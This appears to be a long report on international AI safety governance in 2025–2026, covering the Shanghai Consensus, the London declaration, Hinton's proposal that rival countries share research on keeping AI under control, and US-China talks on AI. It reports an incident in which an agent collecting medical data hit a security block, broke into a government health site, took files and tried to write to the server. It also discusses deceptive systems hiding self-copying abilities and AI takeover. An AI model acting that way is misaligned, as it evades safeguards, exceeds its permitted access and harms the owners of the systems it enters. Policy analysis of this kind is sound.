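The second demand is harder, partly because actions and abilities need different checks. Inspectors can observe that a system has copied itself only after it has done so. To prevent this, they have to measure whether the system can copy itself, and a deceptive system might hide that ability. Inspectors would also need access that companies and governments are reluctant to give. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how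 to carry out independent checks without exposing model weights and trade secrets. Writing for a Tsinghua University security centre, Dong also warns that deciding where to set the red lines would remain political even with technical checks.

Nobody has shown how to build a safe-by-design system as capable as today's best models. At the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented an early step, a project that uses formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets a specification) to check code that AI agents write. This is useful, but proving that the code is correct does not prove anything about the network that wrote it, and nobody has a specification for "does not deceive people" that is precise enough to use in a proof.

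The published summaries leave out most of what a government would need to act. They don't specify who would appoint the inspectors, whether inspectors could enter a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou, how much evidence would show that a line had been crossed, or what would happen next. The earlier statements were more specific about penalties. The Oxford statement included shutdown, and the Venice statement included limits on market access. A short statement can't cover everything a treaty would, and the details are for governments to negotiate. But China and the United States are most likely to disagree about those details, so agreement among scientists on the principle is only weak evidence that a treaty is possible.

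### Who signed, and who did not

Jin and Qian reported that Hinton signed with "over 20" AI experts. The IDAIS website lists 32 names, which is consistent with that figure, and some people may have signed after the release.

Eight of the 32 signatories work for the meeting's three hosts: three at the Safe AI Forum, three at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, is listed as a prominent attendee but not as a signatory. Six people signed all four statements from Oxford to Shanghai: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. The organisers invite people already interested in extreme risks, so the Consensus isn't evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. It does show that some eminent scientists in both countries will sign the same description of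 the danger, even though their governments rarely agree on technology.

Few of the companies building the most advanced AI are represented among the signatories. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody signed from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. Chinese industry was better represented in Beijing in 2024, when the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance both signed, but nobody from either company is on the Shanghai list.

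No serving minister signed. The signatories closest to government were two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that Yu Xiaohui heads. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, also signed. There was no equivalent signatory from the American government. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute and an official of the country's technology regulator had signed in Venice but did not sign in Shanghai.

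The signatures commit only the people who signed, so Bowman's does not commit Anthropic to anything, and the Chinese think tank's involvement does not mean that China accepted inspections.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two months later, a much larger group took up the second demand. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. According to the Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the nonprofits CHAI, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised it. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reported that more than 200 people signed, including Hinton, former heads of state, a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

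The signatories asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The deadline was new, and it made the call easier to judge than the Shanghai Consensus. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

Even supporters of red lines have found it hard to agree on where to draw them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that participants discussed. Loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction overlap with the Beijing list of 2024. The others are manipulation and children's safety, AI in charge of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and military escalation, and human rights and justice. Not all participants endorsed the specific proposals. Adding areas attracts more supporters but also gives governments more to reject.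 A country willing to ban self-copying AI might not give up autonomous weapons or let foreigners judge its record on human rights.

### The London declaration

The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. This time the scientists focused on people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in full. In it, they warn that groups or individuals with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expect biological misuse to follow more slowly.

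The London proposals are far more concrete than the published Shanghai demands. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay wide release. A "legal compact" would make these commitments stronger than voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could fix weaknesses first. For biology, the scientists wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also wanted the most dangerous material removed from the training data of models that anyone can download.

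The London proposal fills some gaps in the Shanghai Consensus, mainly by adding a trigger and a consequence. It also has each leading country's own evaluators do the testing, whereas the Shanghai scientists wanted an international body to coordinate verification. National testing is easier to arrange because no government has to admit foreign inspectors, but each country must rely on the other's word. The London scientists did not specify the thresholds or a punishment for companies that ignore them.

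The London text mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, near the end, among "the broader set of risks ahead". Nine months earlier, many of the same people had said that some systems were already undermining their creators' control. The change of emphasis makes political sense, because Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear a terrorist with a powerful model, whether or not they accept a disputed theory about what goals AI might have. But only three months later, AI agents themselves carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

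It is unclear whether Hinton signed in London. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders, Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell, and refers to many others. Neither Tsinghua account mentions Hinton. A university would have had good reason to name a Nobel laureate who attended, so he was probably not there, but he could have signed without attending.

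## Hinton's proposal that rival countries share research on keeping AI under control

Hinton ended his keynote by proposing that each country set up an institute to study how to train AI that does not want to take control from people, and that the institutes share their results. This would need neither a treaty nor inspectors, whereas the Shanghai Consensus would have countries accept common limits and let outsiders check their compliance. In an interview with the business news service Yicai during the conference, he suggested that each country do this as its own sovereign research, according to Jin and Qian. Two weeks earlier he had called for international institutes to work on training benevolent AI, Digital Watch reported. National institutes would be easier to arrange because no government would have to let a rival's scientists into its laboratories.

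One of the proposal's two premises is that countries' interests coincide on keeping AI under control, although they conflict on most other subjects. Hinton does not expect governments always to cooperate against dangerous uses of AI, because they use cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation against each other. But none of them wants AI to take over. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Yicai, and he thought a country that found a good way to prevent a takeover would be "very happy to share it".

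The proposal's other premise is technical. China Daily quotes Hinton as saying that the techniques for training a benevolent AI may be "moderately independent" of those for making AI smarter. If he is right, a country could publish everything it learns about making AI benevolent and still keep any lead it has in making AI smarter.

### Whether a shared fear is enough

Hinton's precedent is the Cold War. In China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), he says that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war in the 1950s, when they disagreed about much else. The precedent is a good one, but his date is early. The two governments opened the Moscow–Washington hotline in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how badly they needed a faster way to exchange messages. In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic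 designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

Those governments had no doubt that nuclear weapons worked, whereas an AI takeover is still a forecast, and some eminent researchers, including LeCun, think it is a poor one. A government that does not believe in the danger has no reason to fund research on preventing it, even if the research would be in its interest.

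Hinton may also have been wrong to count weapons among the issues on which rival countries won't cooperate. The clearest agreement on AI between the United States and China before 2026 came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivals compete to have better weapons, but neither wants an accidental war. However, the agreement required both sides to give up very little, and neither can easily check that the other is keeping it.

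Even two governments that fear an AI takeover equally might race towards one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country would lose 100 points in a takeover. A country that races takes 10 points from its rival but raises the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points, which is an average loss of 5 points for each country. If one country races alone, it gains 5 points overall and its rival loses 15. If both race, their advantages cancel out and each loses 10. Each country is therefore 5 points better off racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

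Suppose one country discovers a method that halves the added risk and has no drawbacks. If its rival is racing, giving the method away leaves the discoverer 2.5 points better off, so it should share even with a country it is trying to beat. The best argument for Hinton's proposal is that sharing can benefit a country even in the middle of a race. Slowing down would not benefit it in this example, but Hinton is not asking for that.

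But the result depends on the method adding no expense or delay. If it requires six months of extra testing, a racing country may accept it and never use it. Making safety easier to achieve also makes racing more attractive, since a country that races runs less risk. In the example, both countries still benefit because each loses 5 points instead of 10 when they race, but they have no more reason to stop than before.

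### Whether safety research gives away an advantage

Bucknall and colleagues examined the technical premise more closely than Hinton did in Shanghai. The group of 22 includes Yoshua Bengio and two staff members of the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the scientists' dialogues, so it is not hostile to cooperation, but it found four ways cooperation could go wrong. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help one rival more than the other. It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It could also let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

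They then judged four areas of research against these risks. They thought two of them the most suitable for rivals:

- **Verification**, meaning ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Much of this work does nothing to improve the system itself, although inspectors in a data centre might learn more than their hosts intended.
- **Protocols**, meaning agreed procedures and standards. These mostly write down what both sides already know.

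Sharing infrastructure and methods for testing models looked riskier. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to improve its performance. One technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models' instructions.

Hinton wants countries to share research on how to train AI to be benevolent, which is not one of the four areas. However, the paper's example of a safety technique that also improves performance, reinforcement learning from human feedback, comes from that field. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers wanted this to bring models closer to human intentions, and it also made them much better products. When OpenAI applied it to its GPT-3 models in 2022, human raters preferred the answers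 of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion.

A method for keeping AI under control could help a rival even if it did not make the rival's models more intelligent. If a developer or an army could be sure that its model would never deceive anyone, it could trust the model with work that people now have to supervise. Lack of trust limits the use of AI, and good alignment research would remove that limit for everyone who received it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly warn that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment.

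Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, were easier to share than alignment research because the Americans could explain early versions without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon. Alignment is part of the training that produces the model, so "moderately independent" probably describes some alignment research but not the work with the most commercial value. Negative results may be the easiest to share. A laboratory that finds that a training method teaches models to hide their aims can warn its rivals without giving them anything to build.

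Scientists already share a good deal of research. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have collaborated more often with China than with any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Hinton's proposal would add to this mainly if governments paid for more safety research or companies released results they now keep private.

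### Two views of China's part

Hinton's proposal requires a Chinese partner that will do the research and publish it. The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which organised the conference session on development and safety. Its founding document includes a call for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and its leaders include Andrew Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. But Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that the association had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. It mostly represented China abroad and could not yet do much research independently.

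People who believe that Chinese concern is real can cite work by the association's members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests in July 2025 covered dangers that Chinese researchers had seldom studied before, such as strategic deception. The laboratory ran the tests with Inspect, free software from the British government's AI safety institute. This is a small example of the sharing between rival countries that Hinton wants, although Inspect only helps people test models and cannot make them benevolent.

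Others see mainly a bid for influence. In 2024 a Communist Party plenum called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test advanced models at home, but China instead created one that talks to foreigners. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that China puts growth ahead of the safety of the most advanced AI in both domestic and foreign policy. Chinese companies also disclose little. In 2025 Concordia AI found that only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published details of their safety assessments.

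Elmgren and colleagues write that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by October 2025, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. They also thought it telling that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of China's own voluntary commitments. An anonymous commenter on their article disputes this, saying that the second round was a plan for future work that no company had yet had the chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had reported in July 2025 on how they carried out the original commitments. The comment is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to make much of DeepSeek's absence.

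The evidence from late 2026 is also mixed. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, which party officials read, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Hinton had described the same danger in Shanghai. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

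Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself, which the Beijing scientists had wanted to forbid in 2024 if it happened without human approval. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". One blogger, jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AI as capable as people but not yet in AI that far surpasses them. If this is correct, they do not yet share the belief most important to Hinton's proposal, because his argument about control concerns AI much more intelligent than its operators.

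A government can both fear losing control of AI and want to lead the world in governing it, so evidence for one motive is not evidence against the other. Speeches and articles take little effort and are consistent with either motive. Funding alignment research and publishing results that a rival could use would be harder to explain as a bid for prestige alone. China had done a little of this by 2025, mostly through the Shanghai laboratory.

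The United States has also created obstacles to sharing research. In March 2025 it placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese association, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. The listing does not prohibit all scientific contact, but its limits are unclear, so an American researcher with a useful result might well decide not to send it.

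### What governments have done since

On the morning of Hinton's keynote, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. It resembles Hinton's idea more in name than in purpose. Hinton wanted a network of national institutes, with no country in charge, to work on the narrow problem of how to stop AI from seeking control. Li's single organisation was part of a programme mainly about spreading the use of AI. Poorer countries may gain a lot from that, but an organisation could do it very well without studying the problem Hinton raised.

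The Jamestown Foundation interpreted Xi Jinping's speech at the July 2026 conference as a bid for global leadership. His presence gave the event more political weight than it had in 2025. However, Hinton's proposal depends on what laboratories publish, which a leader's speech alone does not change.

The talks between China and the United States were closer to Hinton's subject. They started before his visit, with an agreement in 2023 and a first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump went to China in May 2026. A week before the leaders met again, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss.

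At that meeting in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told China Central Television that he understood the channel was already running. Chris Lehane, who heads global policy at OpenAI, said his company had discussed something like the Cold War "red telephone".

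Two incidents from 2026 show why such a channel could matter. In June an OpenAI agent collecting medical data ran into a security block, got into the website of an Australian government health institute, took internal files and tried to write to the server. If an American company's agent did this to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. In September CNN reported that an intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that American forces had prepared to board the ship before an officer checked the report.

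An incident channel deals with accidents after they happen, while Hinton's institutes would try to prevent the worst one. The channel is much closer to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommended. They also explain that it would need a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules about how serious an incident must be before a country reports it, what the country must reveal and to whom. Without these, each government could choose not to count incidents that embarrass it.

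Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds few details, according to jacquesthibs. In these accounts, neither country commits to funding or sharing research on benevolent AI. There is also no evidence that Hinton's visit caused any of these steps.

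### What Hinton said in late 2026

In November 2026 Hinton gave a long interview to Margaret Hoover for the American public television programme *Firing Line*. The Chinese news site Guancha published a translation, which appears as 网易's *“AI教父”杰弗里·辛顿：中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). According to the headline, Hinton thinks China understands AI much more deeply than the American government does. The translated headline may not reflect his exact words, and "China" could mean its leaders, its scientists or both. The view does fit his criticism of American policy in the interview, where he said that AI in the United States was almost entirely unregulated and that the federal government's idea of letting AI companies regulate themselves was absurd.

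If China's leaders do understand the danger better, that understanding has not led them to slow their companies down. It might make them more willing to talk, which is all Hinton's proposal requires of them at first.

He had also shortened his timeline for superintelligence from 10 or 20 years after people inside the large technology companies told him it might come within a few. Hoover asked about the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who accepts that AI has urgent risks but thinks talk of extinction is exaggerated and distracts from them. In Phoenix's copy of the translation, Hinton answers by contrasting experts who gave up jobs at AI companies to warn the public with company owners who say there is nothing to worry about. This is a fair reason to distrust the owners, but it does not answer Li, because she does not deny that AI has risks.

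Hinton most undermined his own proposal when he said that hardly anyone is studying how to make AI care about people. Sixteen months after he asked countries to share such research, there was very little of it to share. Governments also had a different aim. In his account of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent talked about keeping humans involved in decisions, but Hinton told Hoover that people will not be able to stay in charge of AI much more intelligent than they are. He wants research on making AI that people would be willing to share the planet with, and nothing Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 requires them to fund it.
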